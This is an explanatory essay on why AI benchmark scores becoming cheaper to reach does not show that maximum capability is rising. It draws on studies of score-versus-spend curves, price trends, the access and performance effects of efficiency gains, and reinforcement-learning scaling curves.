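# Efficiency gains and performance ceilings: why reaching a benchmark score more cheaply does not show that maximum AI capability is rising

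## What is the difference between a cheaper score and a higher maximum?

Researchers compare AI systems mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, that every system attempts under stated rules, and the score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right. A new system can improve on older ones in two ways. It may reach a score that older systems also reached, but for less money, or it may reach a score that no older system could reach at any price. Either improvement can happen without the other, but a single system may bring both, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

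Whether a cheaper score or a higher maximum matters depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants to sort its customers' emails cares how much a good-enough score costs. Someone who wants to know whether AI can break into a well-defended network yet needs to look at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at the time, and can't learn this from a drop in the price of last year's abilities.

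### Tokens and compute

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce text. They use computing power, or "compute", at two stages. Training compute goes into building the model, and the developer pays for each training run once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task, so its cost recurs with every task.

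Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Developers charge by the token, as OpenAI does according to its *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, so a token count can stand in for a bill. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, also produce tokens that do not appear in the answer, so a one-line reply may rest on many pages of hidden text.

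The budget of money or tokens a tester gives a model now matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the first large run and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more training. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools during a test, condenses earlier work when the text grows too long, and stops the run when the budget runs out. For scoring purposes, a system is therefore a model together with its harness.

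### The score curve

In a July 2026 note on this subject, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, defines s(x) as the score a system gets when someone spends x on it, in money, tokens or time. The graph of s(x), the system's score curve, usually rises quickly and then flattens, but how soon it flattens varies a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far above the usual ones. Most of the team work at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI's summary of the findings, *More compute, more capability*, reports that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, scores kept rising even past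 ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

One can read such a curve in several ways, and METR's note sorts them. For present purposes three matter most.

The first is the score, s(x), at a budget the tester picks. METR calls this the typical way to report an evaluation, and it works well if the curve flattens early.

Reversing the question gives the spend at a fixed score, which is the least spending a system needs to reach a chosen target. The lowest such figure among all available systems is the cost of a fixed score, the usual quantity in studies of falling AI prices. METR notes that a system has a spend at a fixed score only if it can reach that score at all.

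The third is the score at the plateau, where further spending barely raises the score. This comes closest to the maximum, the highest score a given system or method would reach however much anyone spent on it, but it is still an estimate. METR points out that some curves never level off, so they have no plateau to report, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from the test's limit on turns or time.

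The first two readings have a longer history in numerical optimisation, where programs search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. In *COCO*, a method for comparing such programs, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) represent a fixed budget as a vertical line on the graph and a fixed target as a horizontal one. They prefer the horizontal line because it yields a ratio with a plain meaning, such as "seven times faster", whereas a solution twice as good may be slightly or enormously harder to find. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) make the same point by comparing a program that is ten times faster with one whose solution is 0.2% better. This partly explains the appeal of price charts for AI, since a tenfold saving is easier to understand than a gain of four points on an examination.

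This preference only partly carries over to AI systems. In the simplest optimisation benchmarks, testers know the best possible value in advance and use it to set their targets. Hansen and colleagues note that a randomised program, restarted often enough, will eventually reach any attainable target. The time it takes is then nearly all that is left to measure. With AI systems, nobody knows beforehand which scores are attainable, and that is often what people want to find out.

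METR's note lists further measures, several of which are fixed-spend or fixed-score readings in other units. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Each agent gets a set amount to spend, so this is a fixed-spend reading converted into human hours. The human-relative cost is what a person would cost divided by what the agent costs for the same score, so it is a fixed-score reading. Other measures use more of the curve. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money. Returns to expenditure measure the curve's slope. If the curve is still climbing steeply where the data end, that is good evidence that the maximum is higher than any score yet measured, but the slope there does not show how much higher.

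### What a falling cost leaves open

Suppose the cost of scoring 70% on some test falls from $100 to $10 in a year. The highest maximum among available systems is at least 70%, because some system reaches that score. But this has been true since the first system reached 70%, whatever that cost, so neither the fall to $10 nor a further fall to one cent would raise the lower bound on the maximum.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the same chart can leave out. It starts with System 1, then adds one of the other two systems.

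| System | Cost of 70% | Highest score at any spend | Chart of "cost of 70%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $100 | no more than 80% | starts at $100 |
| System 2 | $10 | no more than 80% | falls tenfold when System 2 joins System 1 |
| System 3 | $100 | at least 90%, for $10,000 | stays flat when System 3 joins System 1 |

System 2 looks like a breakthrough on this chart because the cost falls from $100 to $10, but it still cannot score above 80%. System 3 scores 90%, which System 1 could not reach at any price, yet the cost on the chart stays at $10. If the systems were released in numerical order, a reader would conclude that progress stopped just when the best score jumped.

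A hypothetical System 4 that reaches 70% for $10 and 95% for $10,000 would look exactly like System 2 on the chart. The tenfold fall in cost is real in both cases, but we can't tell from it whether a system's maximum is unchanged or much higher.

Tracking the cost of a higher score, such as 85%, helps a little. The chart would be blank for Systems 1 and 2 and would show its first figure, at most $10,000, when System 3 arrived. That first figure would show that the maximum had risen, but later price declines would not. A price series can begin only once some system has reached the chosen score, so the informative event is always the first point on the chart, before there is any trend. Comparing scores at a fixed spend can also miss a higher maximum. At $100, System 3 scores 70%, no better than System 1, and its advantage appears only when a tester spends far more.

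A price-performance frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and score, works better than any one of these charts. System 1 drops off the frontier when System 2 arrives, while System 3 stays on it because of its 90% score. Readers still need to distinguish the cheap end from the expensive end, because movement at the cheap end doesn't show whether the maximum score has risen.

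A system can reach the same scores for less money without raising the maximum score. Suppose System 2 gets the same score for any amount of spending x that System 1 gets for 10x, so that s₂(x) = s₁(10x). The whole curve moves to the left, but its maximum stays the same, because both systems reach the same set of scores when x can be any amount. A developer might get something like this by distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

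According to METR, if each new generation of models only reached the same scores at lower cost, a measure of cost efficiency would be enough to rank them. METR doubts that this is the usual case, because newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any budget. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations came mainly from reach (which tasks a model can solve at all) and reliability (how often it solves them), and less from token efficiency (how few tokens it needs). So the curve of score against spending often does rise between generations. The evidence for this comes from measurements at high budgets, and a price chart could not have shown it.

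Falling prices may be circumstantial evidence of a rising maximum if the same research tends to produce both cheaper and better systems. But anyone who argues this needs separate evidence that the two improvements go together, because price charts show only the first.

### Access and performance

The more serious reply is that somebody can use the saved resources to reach a higher score. The standard account of this comes from research on how AI capabilities spread. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines what happens when a better method gets more out of the same training data. It writes performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and treats the better method as if it increased the data from d to some larger amount g(d). This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less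 data, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data yields higher performance. On a graph of performance against data, the access effect is the horizontal gap between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical gap.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, credit the earlier paper for the two effects and apply them to money spent on training compute. Better chips increase the computation a dollar buys, and better algorithms increase the performance that computation produces. A better method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Effective compute is physical compute times that multiplier. When measured in training compute, the access effect is also called catch-up progress, meaning that it takes less computation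 over time to match a level somebody has already reached. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a well-known test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They illustrate the two effects with three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. Budgets stay constant, everyone has the same access to new methods, and each actor can use only the models it trains itself. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At time 0, nobody can afford to train such a model. By time 1, methods have improved enough for the large investor to do so, while the other two have better models that still fall short. The secondary actor reaches the threshold at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then, the two larger spenders are well beyond it. The same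 improvement in methods that lets the individual reach an old capability also lets the large investor reach new ones.

This is consistent with the argument from the price chart, because a method can improve the performance a given budget buys without raising the maximum that any budget could buy, as with the sliding curve. But budgets are limited in practice, so if the large investor's curve is still rising at the sum it can afford, a saving will raise the best performance anyone actually achieves.

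The two sides disagree about that "if", and the model does not show which is right. Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always improves performance and derive the performance effect from that assumption. Pilz and colleagues likewise assume that the same compute yields better performance in each successive period, and they describe their graphs as conceptual. They also measure performance directly, for example by a model's error on test data, and an improvement in that measure need not raise a benchmark score. Their horizontal axis shows spending on training, with a different model at each point, whereas METR's shows spending on the use of one finished system.

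Pilz and colleagues describe what happens when performance levels off. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so leading developers have almost nothing left to gain from a better method. The access effect continues, however, and smaller actors close the gap. In such a field, the cost of a good score keeps falling for years while the best score hardly changes.

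### Three things called a ceiling

Writers on benchmarks use "ceiling" to mean at least three things. The first is the system's maximum, defined earlier. The second is the benchmark ceiling, the highest score the test can register. This is at most 100%, and faulty questions can lower it. If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%. The third is the record score, the highest measured so far for any system, at whatever budget the test allowed.

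Leaving lucky runs aside, the record cannot exceed the maximum score of the system that set it, and no system's maximum can exceed the benchmark ceiling. The gaps between the three can be wide. If a laboratory spends only $100 testing System 3, it may record 70% for a system that can reach 90%. AISI describes a score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound. If another laboratory repeats the test with $10,000, the record rises to 90% although no system has changed. A higher record therefore shows more than a lower price does, because it establishes that the maximum is at least that high, but it does not show when the maximum reached that level.

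A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. The remaining differences can matter in use even if they look trivial. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time, which on average completes 99 tasks before its first error. At 99.9% it completes 999, so a gain of less than one percentage point means about ten times as much work between failures.

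## How have the cost of a fixed score and the cost of the best score moved?

The cost of a fixed score has fallen, while the cost of the best score has risen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both with the same data in *The Price of Progress*. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly five to twelve a year. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

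### The cost of a fixed score

The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. Token prices come from the Internet Archive's saved pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, supplied the scores and the number of tokens each model used. The cost of one run of the test is the number of tokens multiplied by the lowest available price per token.

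Gundlach and colleagues did this for three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. AIME here means a set of mock papers for an American school mathematics contest, and in SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software. The team counted a model again whenever its price changed, so 93 models give 138 data points on GPQA-Diamond, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 points from 19 models. They left out price increases because these generally occurred when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. This is reasonable, but it biases the results towards faster price declines.

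Few models score exactly the same, so one can't simply compare their prices. The team instead fitted a regression, a formula that describes all the models at once:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is the date in years, and the logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs on a given date, and β₂ measures how the cost of a fixed score changes each year. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, β₂ is about −1.67, so this cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

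The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. This table gives 90% confidence intervals for that estimate.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | Interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

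A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the SWE-bench Verified result, which rests on 13 data points, is compatible with no progress. The other two costs clearly fell, although the size of each fall is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. The columns differ partly because a later model can enter the best-value sample only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones. This selection is suitable for estimating what a careful buyer pays for a score, but it overstates how fast the typical model improved.

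Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and competition rather than better AI. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Providers compete to serve these models, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. Among best-value open models, costs fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, because the same computing performance costs 30% less each year. The remaining factor of a little over 3 is what they attribute to algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. Costs fell faster among all best-value models, open and closed. Under this method, the difference reflects competition, which contributes a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on AIME.

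The threefold algorithmic gain is what remains after accounting for the other factors, so it includes any error in estimating them. It also depends on selecting the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the hardware trend alone would produce. Even so, separating the factors matters when prices are used to measure technical progress. A provider that accepts a thinner profit lowers the price of a score without changing the system's maximum score or the score it reaches with a given number of tokens.

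Costs don't fall equally fast at every score, although the regression assumes they do. When the team sorted models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score, costs fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band and 31 a year in the highest. The middle band, from 40% to 60%, gave no good fit because prices there dropped suddenly, perhaps when competition increased.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a newer Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, found something similar when it tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a score falls by about 66% a quarter just after some model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. If sustained for a year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. The early fall may be faster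 because the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until others catch up, though the study did not test this.

Even a 31-fold fall in the cost of a score near the top of the scale shows only that the first system to reach that score was expensive and that others soon matched it for less. It doesn't show that the best score is rising quickly, because the fall begins only after some system has reached the score.

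### The cost of the record

The cost of running whichever model holds the record has risen, even though inference prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues use simple arithmetic to explain how both can happen. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but raising the score by another 1% takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs 100 ÷ 10 = 10 times as much as the old one.

Suppose that last year's record cost $100 to set and the same work costs $10 this year. A buyer who is content with last year's score now pays a tenth as much. A laboratory that wants the next 1% pays $1,000, ten times what last year's record cost, although it pays the same price as the buyer for each unit of inference.

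The range of three to eighteen times is rough, because the dataset contains only seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. Still, other cost figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars for some models. In the dataset, the average cost of running a benchmark across all models has stayed flat or risen despite cheaper tokens, because newer models tend to be larger and reason for longer. The cost of training the most capable models has also risen by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited by Hindustan Times.

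The cheapest models and the most accurate ones also tend to come from different developers. In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low-priced and mid-priced parts of the price-performance frontier on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models made up most of the end with the fewest errors.

### How much of the progress came with higher spending?

If record scores cost more to reach each year, some of the progress may reflect larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from two lines of evidence that roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond is associated with higher inference prices.

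One approach is to track the best score over time among models that cost less than a given amount to test. The team did this for GPQA-Diamond. With no cap on cost, the best score keeps rising, but under a low cap it has levelled off. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a cap makes little difference. A model that cost $0.10 to test on AIME matched the score a $1 model had reached about three months earlier. The team suggests that scores on these two benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which does not directly raise the cost of using a model.

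The other way is to regress the score on the date, then add cost to the regression and see how much the yearly gain shrinks. The result depends on which models are included.

In the best-value sample of 53 data points, the logit of the GPQA-Diamond score rises by 1.30 a year. The ratio of right to wrong answers therefore grows about 3.7 times a year, enough to lift a score from 50% to 79%. When the regression accounts for cost, the logit rises by only 0.68 a year, which supports the claim of "about half" in this sample. At that rate, the ratio roughly doubles each year, and a score of 50% becomes 66%.

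Among the seven models that set records, the yearly gain is 1.00 with or without accounting for cost. Models that were expensive for their date did not set higher records than the trend would predict, so none of the progress in this sample is associated with higher spending.

The best-value sample shows how much a buyer with a fixed budget gains by waiting a year. It includes models at every price, and most of them never held a record, so it is weak evidence about the highest achievable score. The record sample contains the right models, but it has only seven points, and the cost of the record rose over time, so the effects of date and cost are hard to separate. On AIME, which has five records, adding cost even raises the yearly gain from 2.50 to 3.30, which suggests that estimates from such small samples are unstable.

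Gundlach and colleagues also report that the GPQA-Diamond frontier advanced 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. That figure compares 1.00 for the record sample, without adjusting for cost, with 0.68 for the best-value sample, after adjusting for cost. The comparison changes both the models and the method, so the 48% does not measure how much higher spending contributed to the records. In the best-value sample, adjusting for cost reduces the yearly gain by about 15% on AIME and about 19% on SWE-bench Verified, so these benchmarks don't support a general rule that the adjustment halves the gain.

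Neither sample can show whether higher spending only moved systems further along existing curves of score against cost. Most models appear at a single setting, which gives only one point on their curve. Testing whether last year's model would have matched this year's record with a larger budget requires running it with that budget.

### Why the price series disagree

Other estimates of the fall in cost range from less than twofold a year to several hundredfold, in large part because they measure the prices of different things. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises a study of the price per token at equal performance. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a correct answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index like those statisticians use for computers, which improve from year to year.

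| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token study | A token from a model that reaches a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times, depending on the score |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
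| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, from a model or a human expert | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3 times on AIME, 25 times on MATH 500 |
| Zhu, per token | A token at equal capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Zhu, per task | A completed task at equal capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Zhu gives the yearly range for the token study, and Gundlach and colleagues give the yearly rates for Erol and colleagues.

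The largest reported declines are in token prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell from $20 to $0.07 in about two years. But the number of tokens needed for a job can change too. If tokens become ten times cheaper and a new reasoning model uses five times as many, the cost of the job only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. Their data also start a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

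Estimates that count tokens can still show a fast decline in cost, as Roodman's does at 13 times a year. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, which puts the fall at 725 times. The 75% is adjusted for lucky guesses and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. Roodman's estimate lies within the interval that Gundlach and colleagues give for AIME and slightly above the one for GPQA-Diamond, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

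The rate of decline also depends on the benchmark. In the Epoch AI report, costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on games and by 50% to 52% on mathematics. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a still faster fall on two programming benchmarks. At its headline rate, costs would fall 64-fold in a year. These figures all come from published tests, and developers may train their models specifically to do well on them. Such training can reduce the cost of a benchmark score more than it reduces the cost of useful work.

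#### The cost of a correct answer

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass as the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $0.10 and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs $0.40 on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The formula does not include the cost of recognising the right attempt, which is small for a sum with a known answer but may be large for a legal opinion.

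To track progress, they take the cheapest option for each problem and average the costs over the whole benchmark. The options include a human expert, who they assume nearly always succeeds. Including the expert keeps the average finite, but it also means the average can fall more when a model solves a new problem than when existing models get cheaper. Suppose an expert would solve each of ten problems for $15, and models can solve five of them for almost nothing. The average cost is then about $7.50. If those models become ten times cheaper, the average hardly changes. If a new model solves a sixth problem cheaply, the average drops to about $6.

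This measure can fall because models became cheaper or because a model solved a problem that no model could solve before, whereas the cost of a fixed score responds only to price. The average alone does not reveal which happened. Once models solve every problem for less than an expert charges, this measure also responds only to price. If expert fees for unsolved problems still make up most of the average, it may fall slowly however quickly models become cheaper.

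Erol and colleagues also checked two common ways of spending more on an existing model. One takes the most frequent answer from several attempts, and the other asks the model to revise its own work. Usually neither saved any money per correct answer, and any savings were small. They conclude that new models produced most of the savings in that period.

#### Why Zhu's index falls so slowly

Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a single capability scale, which he estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. The main index falls by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, which is much slower than the other estimates in the table. In logarithms, the fall is 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

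One reason is that the index tracks the whole market, while the other studies track the cheapest model that is good enough. An average better describes the many buyers who do not switch models every month. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year for the two levels he tried. His study differs from the others in using prices per token, a more recent period and different thresholds. Nobody has yet worked out how much each difference contributes.

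Quality-adjusted prices in the index fell because more capable new models entered the market at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Individual models hardly became cheaper after their release, with posted prices falling about 7% a year, and the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. Two months with important releases, February and September 2025, account for half of the total fall in quality-adjusted prices.

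So in this market, a lower price for a given capability mostly means a better model for the same money. But "better" here refers to the average capability of the models on sale, which can rise for years as weaker models catch up with the best one, even if the best one doesn't improve.

The size of the fall also depends on how far apart the scale places the models. Zhu found irregularities in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.34, with an interval that includes no fall.

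The index gives no clear result for completed tasks, where it would be most useful. Zhu estimated three series. Two rose and one fell, but the uncertainty in each includes both a rise and a fall. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the per-task finding of its first version. It also does not refute the thirteenfold fall that Epoch AI reported, because its per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

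### Larger tasks or higher spending on the same task?

Some researchers worry that the rising cost of the best results means progress can't last. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the well-known charts of growing time horizons leave out the cost of the work. He writes that over seven years, AI systems grew about 4,000 times larger and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If each further gain requires such increases, AI labour may become too expensive to use.

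In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the cost of running an AI system can rise for two different reasons. The system may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or its cost may rise relative to a person's for the same task. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from this higher relative spending.

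Suppose an AI system does a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $100. Its successor does a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $1,000. The cost has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what the person would charge. Costs could keep rising this way without AI becoming more expensive relative to people. If the $50 instead goes toward doing the original one-hour job more reliably, the cost rises from 5% to 50% of the person's charge. Another tenfold increase would make the system five times as expensive as the person.

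Greenblatt expects a system's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's would, until the returns to further spending diminish sharply. A more capable system stays in the proportional range for longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. A reader of the essay suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

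The questions on GPQA-Diamond are the same every year, so the human cost of the whole exam changes only with wages. When the cost of the record score on such an exam rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, the cost relative to a human must rise almost as fast. The increase that Gundlach and colleagues measured is therefore the less sustainable kind. How long it can continue depends on where it starts. From 1% of the human cost, the record score would reach parity in a little over four years if its cost tripled each year, and in about 19 months if it rose by a factor of 18. Time-horizon tests include longer tasks, so rising costs there are easier to reconcile with a constant share of the human cost.

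The maximum score can rise even when relative spending rises too. The invented System 3, for example, needed $10,000 for a score that System 1 could not reach however much was spent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that a model can often solve more tasks simply by spending more on each, but argues that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. It gives many of METR's tasks as examples. Ord and Epoch AI agree that the training achieves this largely by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs. The extra tokens raise the cost, but they are also part of how the newer model can solve the task at all.

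## How can a method reach a score for less without being able to score higher?

A training method can save compute by learning faster without raising the score at which it stops improving. Reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI's reply to Ord credited with making new tasks possible, is a good case to examine because researchers have measured both how fast scores rose and where they stopped rising in the same training runs.

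In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong, for example by comparing the answer with a key or running the code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less like the wrong ones.

### Speed and maximum in one equation

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing versions of this training. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the average share of correct attempts. This share, R, followed an S-shaped curve as training compute,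 C, increased:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start. A is the method's maximum, the score that the curve approaches as training compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steep the curve is, and a steeper curve starts more slowly. When B is 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of Cmid and 91% at ten times Cmid. When B is 2, those figures are 1% and 99%.

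Cmid and B therefore determine how soon a method reaches a score, and A determines whether it can reach that score at all.

Two invented methods both start from zero and have B = 1, so the equation simplifies to R = A × C / (C + Cmid). The compute needed for a score R is then R × Cmid / (A − R).

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, A | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cmid | 1,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
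| Compute for a score of 0.40 | 4,000 GPU-hours | about 7,600 GPU-hours |
| Compute for a score of 0.55 | out of reach | about 36,700 GPU-hours |

Method 1 is ahead until about 12,600 GPU-hours, where both methods score 0.46. A laboratory that compared them at 5,000 GPU-hours would see Method 1 lead by 0.42 to 0.34 and might drop the other method, which has the higher maximum. If Method 1 then became ten times as efficient, its Cmid would fall to 100. A score of 0.40 would take 400 GPU-hours instead of 4,000, but Method 1 still could not reach 0.55.

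### What saved compute and what raised the maximum

Real changes to training can also have different effects on how fast a model improves and the maximum score it can reach. Chips usually alternate between writing attempts and updating the model, which leaves some of them idle. PipelineRL runs both jobs at once and sends each update straight to the chips writing attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that it reached a similar A with much less compute. Normalisation, which rescales rewards before each update, made little difference in any of the three forms they tried.

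By contrast, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The added precision reduced this mismatch.

Some changes do not fit neatly into either group. The paper's summary lists the data curriculum, the choice of problems to practise on, among the changes that mostly affect efficiency. But in one of its experiments, A increased when the model stopped practising problems it already solved at least 90% of the time. An appendix also attributes a change in A to PipelineRL, although the main text describes the two values of A as similar.

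The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Every version ended up with about the same A, within the roughly 0.02 variation between repeated runs. The extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this recipe, though it still helped a larger one. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore shows what the extra precision did for one less stable method, and other methods may gain much less.

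Some of the changes that raised A also slowed training down, as Method 2 does in the invented example.

| Training run | Cmid, in GPU-hours | Maximum, A |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL with standard settings | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

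With longer outputs or larger batches (the amount of work the model learns from at each update), the model needed over four times as much compute to make half of its gain, so a short trial would have been evidence against both changes.

The equation describes one model and one set of training data, so 0.610 is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Llama 4 Scout has a higher A, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

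A is also an extrapolation, since nobody can train a model forever. In the longest run, the team fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and obtained an A of 0.645. A power law, another common type of curve, put the maximum at 1.0 when fitted to nearly the same data. Scores over the next 50,000 GPU-hours followed the S-shaped curve closely and clearly fit it better than the power law, but there is always some doubt about what would happen after a run ends.

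Finally, R is the average success rate of single attempts. It can rise because the model solves new problems or because it more often solves problems it already solved occasionally. In McFadyen and colleagues' terms, A may reflect reach or reliability, and the equation does not separate them.

### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by allowing models many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, and pass@256 allows 256 attempts at each problem.

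Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems on 3% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 3%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%, because the chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.97²⁵⁶, or about 0.04%. After training, the model solves eight of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen to 48%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 80%. The base model does better if both get more than about 53 attempts per problem.

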